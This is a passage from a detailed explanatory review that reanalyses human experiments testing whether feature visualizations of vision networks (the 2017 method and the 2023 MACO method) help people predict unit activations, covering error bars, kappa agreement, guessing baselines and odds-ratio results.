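Crowdworkers who saw feature visualizations picked the copy with the higher activation in 67% of trials, as did those who saw natural images. Those who saw no references did so in 60% of trials, so both kinds of image helped only a little. If visualizations make clear a cause that natural images leave ambiguous, they should have helped more than natural images did.

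| References | Crowdworkers | First authors | Crowdworkers' time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 ± 3% | 62 ± 3% | 3.9 ± 0.5 s |
| Synthetic | 67 ± 4% | 69 ± 5% | 7.1 ± 1.1 s |
| Natural | 67 ± 3% | 73 ± 3% | 6.1 ± 1.0 s |
| Mixed | 67 ± 3% | 68 ± 4% | 7.8 ± 1.0 s |
| Blurred | 66 ± 3% | 70 ± 4% | 9.0 ± 1.3 s |

Each ± is two standard errors. A standard error estimates how much an average would shift if the experimenters repeated the session with a new group of the same size, so 67 ± 4% means the true average probably lies between 63% and 71%. Most of this uncertainty is due to luck, because each participant answered only 18 main questions. Even if all 50 people in a group were equally good, the average over their 900 answers would have an error of about ±3 points.

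Zimmermann and colleagues report slightly different figures in different places. For feature visualizations, the abstract in the conference proceedings gives 68 ± 4%, while the results text, the chart and the abstract on their project page give 67 ± 4%. For the other kinds of reference, the results text gives a range from 66 ± 3% to 67 ± 5%, but the abstract and the chart give ±3 at the upper end. Neither discrepancy is large enough to change a conclusion.

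### References of any kind helped a little

The researchers compared each pair of conditions with a Mann-Whitney U test, which matches every person in one group with every person in the other and counts how often the first person scores higher. If the groups are equally good, that should happen about half the time. The no-reference group differed significantly from each of the other four (p < 0.05), but those four did not differ significantly from one another.

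The seven-point gain from references is small, since the average participant answered about 11 of 18 questions correctly without them and about 12 with them. The groups with references scored 17 points above chance, but the control group scored 10 points above it, so most of that margin did not depend on the references. Simply choosing the copy whose main object is uncovered gives 63% accuracy.

Even the seven-point gain may be inflated, for two reasons. All four comparisons use the same control group, so if those 50 people happened to be weak, every kind of reference would look helpful. The control group also faced laxer checks, which let more careless workers through. But carelessness would have to be very common to explain the whole gap. If the attentive members of the control group scored 67% and the rest clicked at random, about 20 of the 50 would have had to click at random to bring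 the average down to 60%.

The two first authors, who certainly weren't answering at random, also did better with references, by 7 points with feature visualizations and 11 with natural images. So the references probably helped, though with errors of this size the true gain from feature visualizations could be from about 2 to 12 points.

### How large an advantage over photographs remains possible

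The paper reports no interval for the difference between the synthetic and natural conditions. A rough one follows from its error bars, although this calculation is not the researchers' own. The two groups consist of different people, so their errors combine as the square root of the sum of squares:

$$(67 - 67) \pm \sqrt{4^2 + 3^2} = 0 \pm 5 \text{ points}$$

The advantage of feature visualizations over photographs is therefore probably between −5 and +5 percentage points. With the abstract's 68%, the range is −4 to +6. With the wider error of ±5 from the results text, the advantage could be at most about 7 points.

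In the matching task, photographs led visualizations by 10 points in the laboratory and 19 online, but neither kind of reference led by that much here. Photographs lost their lead once the question was about interventions, which might give advocates of visualizations some comfort. But having references helped by only seven points in total here, which leaves much less room for one kind to outperform the other.

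The results are also compatible with visualizations helping twice as much as photographs do, as they would if the true accuracies were 60% without references, 65% with photographs and 70% with visualizations. An experiment of this size would find a significant difference between 65% and 70% only about half the time. The true difference would have to be about 7 points, as large as the entire benefit of the references, for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

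So "no evidence of an advantage" and "evidence of no advantage" come apart here. Failing to find a significant difference supports the first. The second requires deciding how small an advantage would be too small to matter, and then showing that the whole plausible range lies below that size. If only a 10-point advantage would matter, the experiment has shown that there is none. If a 3-point advantage would matter, it hasn't. The advocates' claim that visualizations separate causes from correlates comes with no number attached, so readers have to choose the threshold themselves. I would

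 put it at about 5 points, which is roughly one more correct answer in a session of 18, and by that standard the result is borderline.

A larger experiment could have narrowed the range. By the same rough arithmetic, the experiment would have needed about 270 people per condition, instead of 50, to have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference. Paying two groups of that size $1.95 a session would have cost about $1,060. The researchers spent $1,989 on all the paper's online experiments, including the pilots and the replication of the matching task.

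On the project page, the researchers write that feature visualizations do not have "any significant advantage" over other visualizations, while in the published abstract they write "any substantial advantage". The first phrase refers to the result of a statistical test and the second to size, so the second is true only if one considers 5 points insubstantial. In the abstract, they then write more cautiously that they "find no evidence" of better causal understanding.

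*Mechanistic Interpretability*, a page on the work of the group's institute, the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, puts the result more bluntly. It cites two large experiments and says that feature visualization fails to "convey more information to humans than simple baselines". That is fair for the matching task, where photographs clearly helped participants more. It is too strong for the occlusion task, where the interval around zero was too wide to show that there was no difference.

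Borowski is more positive about feature visualizations in her thesis summary. She concludes that people can learn from them what units respond to, and that natural exemplars are also useful, sometimes more so. She adds that "different claims have to match the experiment", which applies to this experiment too.

### Equal accuracy, different answers

The synthetic and natural groups had the same average score, but people in the natural group agreed with each other more. The researchers compared answers trial by trial using Cohen's kappa, which measures how often two people make the same choice beyond what chance would produce. A kappa of 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa averaged 0.33 ± 0.05 between two people who both saw photographs and 0.14 ± 0.04 between two people who both saw feature visualizations.

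Some agreement is inevitable when people are often right. Two people who each answer 67% of trials correctly, with errors that have nothing to do with each other, agree on

$$0.67^2 + 0.33^2 \approx 0.56$$

of them. Chance agreement is 0.5, so kappa is (0.56 − 0.5) / 0.5, or about 0.12. The people with visualizations agreed hardly more than that. Those with photographs agreed much more, which means that they tended to get the same trials right and the same trials wrong.

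Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that people draw more consistent information from natural images because they are more familiar with them. If so, most viewers form the same idea about a unit from nine photographs of dogs, whether or not it is correct, but their ideas vary more when they see nine feature visualizations. That would be a drawback for a technique promoted for its precision. However, the agreement figures cannot show which ideas people had.

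### Whether the participants tried

Scores in the four conditions may also have been similar because the crowdworkers paid little attention to the references. The researchers give several reasons to doubt this, some stronger than others.

The project page calls the first authors' own scores the most intuitive of these reasons. Zimmermann and Borowski, who designed the task and cared about it, scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the crowdworkers, depending on the condition. The 6-point gap, in the natural condition, is the only one larger than the two groups' combined errors, so crowdworkers may have missed some useful information in the photographs. The gap with visualizations was 2 points, so there is little sign that more effort would have made the visualizations much more useful.

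These scores come from 20 sessions but only two people, so the error bars understate the uncertainty about experts in general. Seeing the same query images repeatedly does not seem to have raised the authors' scores much, since the mixed and blurred conditions came last and neither beat the natural condition.

The exclusion rules removed the most obvious carelessness, but participants who understood the task and were attentive enough to pass the easy catch trials may still not have studied the references on difficult trials. Everyone who finished a given kind of session also received the same fee, regardless of how many answers they got right.

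Participants took between 6 and 9 seconds per answer with references and about 4 seconds without them. The extra time suggests that they looked at the references, but it doesn't show how well they used them, since nine more pictures take longer to look at. Six or seven seconds is also not long to work out what nine strange images have in common and then compare two covered copies. At that pace, the 18 main trials took about two minutes.

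The researchers also quote comments from an optional text field, such as "I did my best" and "interesting task". People who write a comment are probably more engaged than the rest, so the comments are weak evidence about participants overall.

Finally, they argue that participants must have used the available information because they agreed with each other more than chance would predict. That agreement rules out widespread random clicking. But pairs of participants without references, who saw only the query images, had an average kappa of 0.28 ± 0.06, twice the figure for people with feature visualizations. Agreement can come from shared guesses about what matters in a photograph, so it is poor evidence that anyone used the references.

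The crowdworkers seem to have made a reasonable effort. The best evidence is that their scores were similar to those of the two authors and higher than the control group's. People who ignored the references would not have outscored the control group.

### Why the mixed and blurred images did not do better

The researchers designed two conditions to help people more than visualizations or photographs alone, but neither did. Crowdworkers scored 67% with the mixture of visualizations and photographs and 66% with the blurred photographs. If we combine the errors as before, the mixture could be at most about 4 percentage points better than plain photographs, and the blurred photographs at most about 3.

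People in the mixed condition, who saw five photographs and four visualizations, answered much like people in the natural condition, who saw only photographs. Agreement between these two groups (kappa 0.30) was about as high as agreement within the natural condition (0.33). Each group's agreement with the synthetic condition was 0.22. People in the mixed condition may have relied on the pictures they could recognize and ignored the others, in which case the visualizations could not have helped them. They did spend longer on each answer (7.8 seconds against 6.1), so they may also have studied the visualizations and found nothing there to change their minds.

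People who saw the blurred images with a sharp square took almost 3 seconds longer per answer than people who saw the same photographs unblurred, and were no more accurate. One explanation is that blurring slows viewers down, because they have to make out each scene from its rough shapes before the sharp part makes sense. Another is that finding the important part was not the main difficulty, since viewers can already tell to look at the head when nine ordinary photographs all contain a dog's head.

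The square, like the occluding patch, is also often too large to separate a dog's eyes from its muzzle, so the blurred images would narrow the choice to the dog's head but no further.

A more general explanation covers all the conditions at once: the difficulty may lie mostly in the query images, where no reference can remove it. A simple model gives a sense of the scale. Suppose that a participant either knows the answer to a trial or flips a coin. If the participant knows a share $k$ of the answers, the expected accuracy is

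$$p = k + \frac{1-k}{2}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad k = 2p - 1$$

By this measure, crowdworkers knew 20% of the answers without references and 34% with visualizations or photographs. The first authors knew 46% with photographs, the best result in the experiment. These shares are only illustrative, because people can partly know an answer. But even the first authors, who built the task, were in effect guessing on more than half of the trials. If the two copies in many of those trials barely differed in how strongly they activated the unit, or if the unit responded to something that people cannot easily name, changing the kind of reference would have made little difference.

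## Guessing rules, difficult units and small activation differences

The control group in the occlusion experiment saw only the query images and got 60% of the trials right. InceptionV1 learned to sort photographs by the objects in them, so a unit that responds strongly to a photograph probably responds to something on the main object. People who guess on that basis will often be right.

### Four rules that need no references

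To measure how accurately participants could guess without references, Zimmermann and colleagues applied four guessing rules to the 180 query photographs.

Important objects in ImageNet photographs tend to be near the middle, so someone following the centre rule picks the copy whose patch lies further from the centre of the image.

Main objects are sometimes off-centre, so the researchers also tested the rule of picking the copy whose patch hides less of the most prominent object. The two first authors and the last author, Wieland Brendel, labelled all 180 trials by hand. In 58 of them, they had very little confidence in their choice, for instance because the photograph had no main object. For these trials, the researchers repeatedly substituted random choices and reported the expected score.

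The variance rule assumes that covering a plain area, such as a blue sky, does little. For each copy, a program computes the standard deviation of the $n$ pixel values $v_i$ under the patch, where $\bar v$ is their average:

$$s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(v_i - \bar v)^2}$$

The rule is to pick the copy with the smaller $s$. Because the patch has the average colour of the pixels it hides, $s$ is also the typical amount by which the patch changes a pixel. The rule therefore selects the copy that differs less from the original.

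The saliency rule uses DeepGaze IIE, a model that predicts where people look in a picture. The model outputs a map of probabilities that add up to 1 over the whole photograph. The rule adds up the probabilities under each patch and picks the copy with the smaller total. If people looked everywhere equally often, each patch would have a total of about 0.16, its share of the image's area. If a patch on the spaniel's head had a total of 0.50 and one on the lawn had 0.03, the rule would pick the copy with the lawn covered.

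| Rule | Pick the copy whose patch... | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Centre | lies further from the centre | 49% |
| Primary object | hides less of the main object | 63 ± 1% |
| Pixel variance | hides the plainer area | 63% |
| Saliency | hides the part people look at less | 61% |

The centre rule did no better than chance. The other three rules did slightly better than the control group and came within 4 to 6 points of the crowdworkers who saw feature visualizations. The researchers conclude that the additional advantage of visualizations "appears limited".

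The object rule may be more accurate than its 63% score. Random choices are right half the time, so about 29 of the 58 doubtful trials count as correct, and the rule gives the right answer in about 69% of the other 122. The paper's appendix also reports 70 ± 2% for the object rule with a majority vote. If the 70% figure is right, someone who knows nothing about a unit but judges carefully which patch hides less of the main object does at least as well as a crowdworker who has looked at nine feature visualizations. The rule's two scores differ by seven points, the same as the difference in accuracy between people who saw visualizations and the control group.

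All these scores come from one set of 180 photographs. With another 180, a score of 63% could easily be 7 points higher or lower, so the order of the best three rules means little. The comparison with the participants is more reliable because they answered the same trials.

### Why references seldom change the answer

References raise a person's score only in trials where they turn a wrong guess into a right one, and they can also do the reverse. The gain is therefore

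$$\text{gain} = \text{share of trials corrected} - \text{share of trials spoiled}$$

In the spaniel trial, knowing that the unit responds to eyes leads to the same answer as assuming that the dog matters. If the unit responded to grass instead, the object rule would give the wrong answer, and nine reference pictures full of grass could correct it.

If a guessing rule is right in 63% of trials, the references can only help people improve on it in the other 37%. People with feature visualizations may have corrected few of their guesses, or they may have corrected more but also changed some right guesses to wrong answers. For example, correcting the guess in 7% of trials and changing no right guesses gives the same average accuracy as correcting it in 12% and changing a right guess to a wrong answer in 5%.

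### Whether people answered as the rules would

Two people can both be right 63% of the time while getting different trials right. Similar accuracy therefore doesn't show that participants followed a rule, and one has to compare answers trial by trial, as the researchers did with Cohen's kappa. *LAION-C* (2025), a paper on testing image-recognition networks with unfamiliar kinds of images, gives the formula as

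$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of trials in which two observers agree, and $p_e$ is the share in which they would agree by chance. With only two options, two observers agree whenever both are right or both are wrong.

Suppose that Anna and Ben answer the same 18 trials and each get 12 right:

| | Ben right | Ben wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Anna right** | 9 | 3 |
| **Anna wrong** | 3 | 3 |

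They agree in 9 + 3 = 12 trials, so $p_o = 12/18 \approx 0.67$. If their errors had nothing to do with each other, they would agree in

$$p_e = \left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^2 + \left(\tfrac{1}{3}\right)^2 = \tfrac{5}{9} \approx 0.56$$

of the trials, which gives

$$\kappa = \frac{0.67 - 0.56}{1 - 0.56} \approx 0.25$$

*Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) also calculates chance agreement from how often each observer is right, in order to compare networks with people. One can instead calculate it from how often each person clicks left or right. If Anna and Ben each click left half the time, $p_e$ is 0.5 and kappa rises to 0.33, because it now includes the agreement that comes from both being fairly good at the task.

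Zimmermann and colleagues describe kappa in a way that fits either version. If they used the accuracy-based one, the kappa of 0.14 between people who saw feature visualizations reflects a small amount of agreement beyond what their accuracy alone would produce.

Even the accuracy-based version of kappa corrects for accuracy only partly, as *Beyond accuracy* concludes. Two people who are each right 90% of the time can disagree in at most 20% of trials, which limits the values that kappa can take. This is a minor problem here because the groups' accuracies were close.

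The researchers computed kappa for all pairs of participants, and between participants and the rules. They left out the object rule because about a third of the trials had no clear answer.

| References | Centre rule | Variance rule | Saliency rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.04 | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| Synthetic | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| Natural | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.40 |
| Mixed | −0.01 | 0.15 | 0.32 |
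| Blurred | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.33 |

Every group agreed most with the saliency rule. Agreement was highest among people who saw photographs, with a kappa of 0.40 ± 0.07, which means they made the same choice as the rule in roughly 70% of trials. If they had agreed with the rule only because both tended to be correct, kappa would have been at most about 0.07, so participants tended to choose the copy whose eye-catching part was still visible.

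Agreement was systematic but fairly low, with no average above 0.40, either between participants or between participants and rules. *LAION-C* reports values from 0.15 to 0.45 between networks and people classifying images, and interprets them as a sign that the two still behave quite differently. The tasks differ, but the comparison makes it unlikely that most participants were simply applying one rule.

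References don't seem to have weakened this tendency. The control group agreed with the saliency rule (0.32 ± 0.10) about as much as people who saw mixed or blurred references. People who saw feature visualizations agreed with it least (0.27 ± 0.07), although the errors overlap. If they had replaced a guess about the photograph with a better idea of the unit, they should also have agreed with each other, but they did so less than any other group.

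The researchers add that the agreement with the saliency rule could also confirm that the network has learned to rely on the "important" part of an image. That would explain why a model of human gaze, which contains no information about any particular unit, gives the right answer more often than chance.

### Easy and difficult units

Accuracy varied a lot between units, but usually little between kinds of reference for the same unit. The unit from the pooling branch of mixed5a, the eighth of the nine modules, was one of the easiest. It seems to respond to yellow and black together, which is easy to see in both its references and its query photographs, even though the photographs show different things.

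At the other extreme, the unit from the pooling branch of mixed3b, the second module, was the only one with accuracy clearly below 50%. (An earlier version of the paper places the below-chance unit in the same module's 3×3 branch.) Neither the references nor the query photographs make clear what the pooling unit responds to.

Random guessing is right half the time, so not knowing what a unit responds to cannot by itself explain a score below chance. To score lower, people have to prefer the wrong copy fairly consistently. They may have assumed that the main object mattered when the unit responded to something else. That assumption is riskier for units in the early modules, which often detect simple patterns, such as curves and textures, that can be anywhere in a picture.

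For most units, accuracy was close to or just above chance. The earlier version of the paper mentions a few units for which people with references scored about 20 points higher than people without them, and treats this as a sign that participants used the references. This is weak evidence because each unit received only 50 answers per condition, so its accuracy in one condition has a margin of error of about ±14 points. The 18 units and four kinds of reference also give 72 comparisons with the control group. Even if references helped by exactly seven points for every unit, up to about six of these comparisons would show a gap of 20 points or more by luck.

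Accuracy also varied between photographs for the same unit. Some of this variation is probably chance, because only five people in each condition judged each photograph. If everyone had a 67% chance of being right, about one photograph in five would get two or fewer right answers out of five.

### Large and small activation differences

Accuracy tended to rise with the relative activation difference, as the researchers had expected. This difference varied widely, even though every query photograph was among those that activated its unit most strongly.

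The researchers measured the trend with Spearman's rank correlation. It is 1 if ranking the pairs of copies by activation difference gives the same order as ranking them by how accurately people judge them, and 0 if the two orderings are unrelated. The correlations ranged from 0.43 to 0.60 in the pooling branch, depending on the references, and from 0.05 to 0.24 in the 3×3 branch. Each branch has 90 pairs of copies (nine units with ten photographs each), so a correlation must exceed about 0.21 to be significant, and most of those in the 3×3 branch could be due to chance. It is unclear why the branches differ.

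The control group, which saw no references, also did better when the activation difference was larger, with a correlation of 0.43 in the pooling branch. The trend therefore cannot be due only to people applying what they had learned about the unit. One plausible reason for it is that a patch lowers the activation sharply when it covers something compact, such as a head, and compact things are often easy to notice.

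Small differences also make it harder to detect the benefit of a good explanation. Suppose that a participant estimates the activation of each copy, as a fraction of the uncovered photograph's activation, with a random error whose standard deviation is $\sigma$. If $d$ is the relative activation difference and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, the participant picks the right copy with probability

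$$P(\text{correct}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

Now take the two invented trials from the description of the experiment, the eye unit with $d = 0.68$ and the fur unit with $d = 0.10$, and let a better explanation cut the error in half:

| Size of the participant's error | Eye unit, $d = 0.68$ | Fur unit, $d = 0.10$ |
|---|---|---|
| $\sigma = 0.50$ | 83% | 56% |
| $\sigma = 0.25$ | 97% | 61% |

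The better explanation adds 14 points in the eye trial but only about 5 in the fur trial. An experiment with many trials like the fur trial would show little difference between a good explanation and a mediocre one, even if people understood the units much better with the good one. The model is optimistic in assuming that people's errors have no consistent direction, which was probably false for the unit with below-chance accuracy.

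### What an average over 18 units can hide

People could average 67% by being right 90% of the time on four units and 60% of the time on fourteen others, so the average may not match their accuracy on a typical unit.

The ±4 point error for the synthetic condition does not account for the choice of units. If the standard deviation of accuracy across units is 15 points, which is a guess, drawing another 18 units at random could move the average by about 7 points either way. Comparisons between conditions are more reliable because everyone answered questions about the same units, but they could also change with other units.

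The average result is also compatible with feature visualizations working well on some units. Suppose that four of the 18 units are clear enough to interpret, that visualizations beat photographs by 10 points on those four, and that the two are equal on the rest. The overall advantage would be about 2 points, far too small for an experiment of this size to detect. The 2021 result therefore doesn't rule out the narrower claim that the technique works for interpretable units.

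That claim would be much narrower than the one the experiment was designed to test, and it would be useful only if researchers could tell in advance which units are interpretable. The matching task gives it little support, because photographs were still more helpful than visualizations even for the units chosen for their clarity.

The practice and catch trials in the occlusion experiment used 13 hand-picked units, which the two first authors rated "easy" or "very easy". Most participants got the catch trials right, so people can do the task when the unit and the photographs are clear. But the control group had different catch trials, so these trials don't measure how much the references helped.

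To test this properly, researchers would have to choose the interpretable units before anyone answers questions about them, then give the same trials to people with and without references. The control group is especially important here because clear photographs may also be easy to guess about. In the pilot for a later version of the occlusion experiment, people without references scored 83%.

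## Repeating the test with a newer visualization method

The 2021 experiment used a feature visualization method published in 2017, and a better method might have helped people more. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) introduced a newer method, MACO, in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* and tested it on people with an adapted version of the occlusion-prediction task. People who saw MACO's images did clearly better than people who saw images made with the 2017 method.

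### Fixing the magnitude

MACO relies on the Fourier transform, which rewrites an image as a sum of striped wave patterns, from broad stripes to fine ones. Each pattern has a magnitude $r$, which is how strong the stripes are, and a phase $\varphi$, which is where the light and dark bands fall. One complex number, $z = r e^{i\varphi}$, represents both, and the inverse transform $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ turns these numbers back into an image.

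The 2017 method also works with waves, optimizing both their magnitude and phase and boosting the broad ones to reduce speckle. Fel and colleagues found that the method fails on recent networks. They used it to make ten visualizations for each of the 1,000 categories of a vision transformer (ViT), a network that cuts an image into tiles and relates every tile to every other. On average, the visualizations had far more energy in the fine waves than ImageNet photographs do. The researchers did not see this excess in older networks such as VGG.

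MACO optimizes only the phase. The magnitude of each wave stays at its average over natural photographs:

$$\varphi^* = \arg\max_{\varphi} \; \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\left[\, a\big(\tau(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r\,e^{i\varphi}))\big) \right] \qquad \text{with} \qquad r = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,|\mathcal{F}(x)|$$

Here $\tau$ is a random crop plus random noise, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average, taken over these random changes on the left and over photographs on the right. The program can move stripes around but cannot make the fine ones stronger, so it cannot fill the image with speckle. The method has no penalty weight $\lambda$ to tune. To justify changing only the phase, the researchers point to experiments in which people recognized objects mainly from phase.

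The constraint has drawbacks. On the FlexiViT network, MACO's images reached an average class score of 5.1. Without the crops, the noise and an optional mask, the score rose to 11.7, but the images looked less natural. The researchers also concede that a visualization may have to depart from the natural spectrum to reveal a spurious feature, which is one the network relies on but shouldn't.

The mask hides parts of the image that have little effect on the activation. Each optimization step already computes how strongly each pixel affects the activation. MACO averages these values over all the steps and makes the regions with low averages transparent.

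Before testing people, the researchers checked whether six other networks would assign the visualizations to the intended category. For a ViT's visualizations, the networks classified 48% to 84% of MACO's images as intended, depending on the network, and 25% to 62% of those made with the 2017 method. These scores show that the images resemble their categories, but the researchers acknowledge that the scores don't show whether people learn anything from the images.

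### Nineteen classes and three networks

They recruited 191 people through Prolific, a website for online studies, in September 2023 and paid them $1.40 for about seven minutes. Each person was in one of four conditions: the 2017 method, MACO with the mask, MACO without it, or no references. People with references saw four feature visualizations per trial, arranged in a square, whereas the 2021 participants had seen nine.

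All the units came from the output layer, which has one unit per category. The activation of the "peacock" unit, for example, is the network's score for "peacock". The researchers used three photographs for each of 19 categories, including llama, hot dog, cowboy boot, computer mouse and three breeds of dog. The networks were VGG16, ResNet50 (a deeper convolutional network) and a ViT.

Each participant answered 57 questions, one for every combination of category and network, and never saw the same photograph twice. As in 2021, they had to pick the query image that a machine favored more. The instructions explained that this was the image that still showed what the machine's favorite images had in common. Everyone first practised on six trials with feedback, using two other categories.

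The researchers excluded 17 of the 191 people for scoring significantly below chance, which meant 21 or fewer right answers out of 57. That left 174. If everyone had guessed at random, about six people would have scored that low, so some of the 17 probably preferred the wrong copy consistently, perhaps because they misunderstood the question.

This is a weaker filter than the five checks used in 2021. It removes only about 3% of people who click at random, and it selects people by the same score that the experiment measures. People without references can also guess honestly and still be consistently wrong. The published analysis does not give the number of the 17 excluded people in each condition, so it is unclear which group's average the exclusions raised most.

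On the other hand, the test had a lot of data, with about 43 people and 2,500 answers per condition, compared with 900 main answers in 2021.

### Moving the second patch

Zimmermann and colleagues placed one patch where it lowered the activation most and the other where the activation stayed highest. Fel and colleagues first tried the same placement in a pilot with 42 people. The second patch often landed on the background, and people without references were right in 83% of trials.

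In 2021, the corresponding figure was 60%. The type of unit probably explains much of the difference. An output unit represents an object category, and the object is easy to spot in most photographs from that category. Choosing the copy whose main object is uncovered is therefore nearly always right, and references can only help in the few remaining trials. The same strategy often fails for hidden units.

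The researchers therefore moved the second patch to cover either an object of a different class in the same photograph or a different part of the same object. They describe no rule for choosing between the two options or for picking the exact spot.

In an invented example, the "cowboy boot" unit has an activation of 12.0 for a photograph of a rider and 3.0 when a patch covers the boot.

| Second patch | Activation | Relative activation difference |
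|---|---|---|
| On the sky (2021 placement) | 11.9 | 0.74 |
| On the saddle (2023 placement) | 10.5 | 0.63 |

The correct answer is the same in both versions. The first patch is placed where it gives the lowest activation, so a patch in any other position leaves the activation at least as high. But a participant without references can no longer choose by avoiding the copy with the hidden object, because both patches hide something that looks important. Someone who has seen boots in the references can still answer easily.

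The new placement makes the control group's guesses less useful and the benefit of references easier to see. The trials are also not typical of what happens when somebody covers part of a photograph, because the researchers designed them so that guessing would fail.

The two kinds of second patch also test different things. If one patch hides the boot and the other the saddle, participants only need to recognize a boot in the visualizations, without knowing which part of it matters. If one patch hides a peacock's head and the other its tail, they have to know which part contributes more. This is much closer to the eyes-or-muzzle problem that visualizations are supposed to solve. The analysis pools both kinds, so the results do not show whether MACO helps with the second.

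### The results as odds

The researchers did not compare average accuracies directly. They fitted a logistic mixed-effects model, which predicts the logarithm of the odds of a right answer. If $p$ is the probability of being right, then

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \beta_{\text{visualization}} + \beta_{\text{network}} + u_{\text{person}} + w_{\text{class}}$$

The last two terms allow for some people being better at the task and some categories being easier. The difference between two values of $\beta$ is a difference in log-odds, so raising $e$ to that power gives an odds ratio, the factor by which the number of right answers per wrong answer changes.

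*Sparks of Explainability*, the doctoral thesis of the study's first author (Fel, 2024), reports the same contrasts as the paper. The odds ratios and rough 95% intervals below are converted from those published figures.

| Comparison | Log-odds difference | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| MACO with mask vs. no references | 0.69 | 2.0 (1.5 to 2.6) |
| MACO without mask vs. no references | 0.92 | 2.5 (1.9 to 3.2) |
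| MACO with mask vs. 2017 method | 0.43 | 1.5 (1.2 to 2.0) |
| MACO without mask vs. 2017 method | 0.66 | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.5) |
| ResNet50 vs. ViT | 0.49 | 1.6 (1.5 to 1.8) |
| VGG16 vs. ViT | 0.35 | 1.4 (1.3 to 1.6) |

All six differences are significant. The 2017 method did not differ significantly from no references, and the two versions of MACO did not differ significantly from each other. If anything, the mask seems to have made the images slightly less useful. Similarly, the blurred photographs in 2021 marked the important region but did not help.

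The gain in percentage points that these ratios imply depends on the control group's accuracy. For illustration, if the control group was right 60% of the time (odds of 1.5), as in 2021, MACO would raise accuracy to about 75% with the mask and about 79% without it. Even if the true baseline was somewhat different, this benefit is much larger than any in the 2021 experiment, where references of any kind added only about seven points.

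Participants found ViT the hardest network. However, the statistical model estimates this difference across all four conditions, including the one without visualizations, so part of it could come from the query images instead of the explanations. For instance, a ViT may lose the most activation when a patch covers something that people don't consider important.

A related problem affects the researchers' conclusion that MACO helps people better understand "deeper models" while the 2017 method does not. This is a claim about how the benefit changes from one network to another, which statisticians call an interaction. The researchers fitted a second statistical model that included the interaction, but chose the simpler one using AIC, a score that rewards fit and penalizes extra terms. The scores were almost tied, at 11,481 for the simpler model and 11,482 for the other, where lower is better.

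The simpler model assumes that MACO's advantage, in log-odds, is the same for VGG16, ResNet50 and ViT, so it can't be evidence that MACO matters most for deep networks. By a rough calculation from the two scores, a direct test of the interaction between method and network would give a p-value of about 0.09. MACO helped on average across the three networks, but there is little evidence about which one it helped most.

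### The 2017 method in both experiments

The older method's images gave people almost the same advantage over no references in both experiments, but the advantage was statistically significant only in 2021.

The 2023 advantage follows from the published contrasts by subtraction. MACO with the mask was 0.69 above the control group and 0.43 above the 2017 method, so the 2017 method was 0.26 above the control group. The figures for MACO without the mask give the same result:

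$$0.69 - 0.43 = 0.26 \qquad\qquad 0.92 - 0.66 = 0.26$$

For 2021, one can convert the accuracies of 67% and 60%:

$$\ln\frac{0.67}{0.33} - \ln\frac{0.60}{0.40} \approx 0.71 - 0.41 = 0.30$$

Neither paper makes this comparison, and the standard errors below are approximate. The 2021 values come from the published error bars, and the 2023 values come from the other contrasts between conditions, which all have a standard error of 0.13.

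| | 2021 experiment | 2023 experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from the 2017 method (log-odds) | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| Odds ratio | 1.35 | 1.30 |
| Approximate standard error | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Gain divided by standard error | 2.7 | 2.0 |
| Published result | Significant | Not significant |

A gain of two standard errors is right at the usual limit for significance. Fel and colleagues used Tukey's correction, which raises that limit when a study compares several groups. With four groups, the limit is about 2.6 standard errors. The 2023 gain fell short of this, although it was nearly as large as the 2021 gain. Their data therefore don't fully support their statement that the 2017 method does not help people. The data are consistent with no benefit, but they fit the 2021 benefit better.

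The match between the two gains is weak evidence that the effects are equally large. The errors are wide enough that either true gain could be between nearly zero and about 0.5, so two quite different effects could easily have produced these numbers. The earlier gain would also be 0.35 instead of 0.30 if calculated from the 68% that the 2021 abstract gives for feature visualizations.

The scales also differ slightly. The mixed-effects model estimates the gain for a given person and category, which tends to be larger than a gain calculated from pooled percentages, so the 2023 figure would probably be a little smaller if calculated as in 2021. The experiments also used different networks, types of unit, patch placements and numbers of reference images. Any of these differences could have raised or lowered the gain, and their effects may have cancelled out by chance.

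Still, the two experiments had consistent results for the older method, which probably helps people a little. The new finding in 2023 is that MACO helps more.

### No photographs and no names

The 2023 MACO experiment had no condition with natural exemplars, so it does not show whether photographs still do as well as visualizations. Fel and colleagues cite the earlier finding that dataset examples are more useful than visualizations and suggest that the visualizations' lack of realism may explain it. They describe MACO as a first step towards fixing this, but did not compare it with dataset examples.

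MACO may not beat photographs, even though it beat the 2017 method in 2023 and photographs only matched that method in 2021. Photographs would probably do better on the output units used to test MACO than they did on the hidden units used in 2021. The photographs that activate a "peacock" unit most strongly mostly show peacocks, so anyone who sees several of them will know what to look for when one patch hides the peacock and the other hides a different object.

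An output unit's name might help people as much as a visualization of it. The unit has a name because it was trained to score higher on pictures with that label. A group that saw only the word "peacock" would have been a demanding baseline and easy to add. If that group had scored as high as the MACO groups, the visualizations would have done no more than convey the name, which researchers already know for output units but generally don't know for hidden ones.

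The result still has some value. An explanation of this kind first requires an image that people recognize, and the 2017 method often seems to have failed to produce one for recent networks. A visualization could also show something that the name doesn't, for example that a network recognizes a ringlet butterfly by the eyespots on its wings. Testing this would require only trials in which both patches cover parts of the same object, plus a group that sees the name.

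Repetition may also have helped the groups with references. Each category appeared three times, once per network, in random order. Someone who recognized a llama in the clear visualizations from one network could have used that to make sense of the less clear ones from another. The averages for ViT may therefore make its visualizations look more helpful than they are.

### VITAL's two user studies

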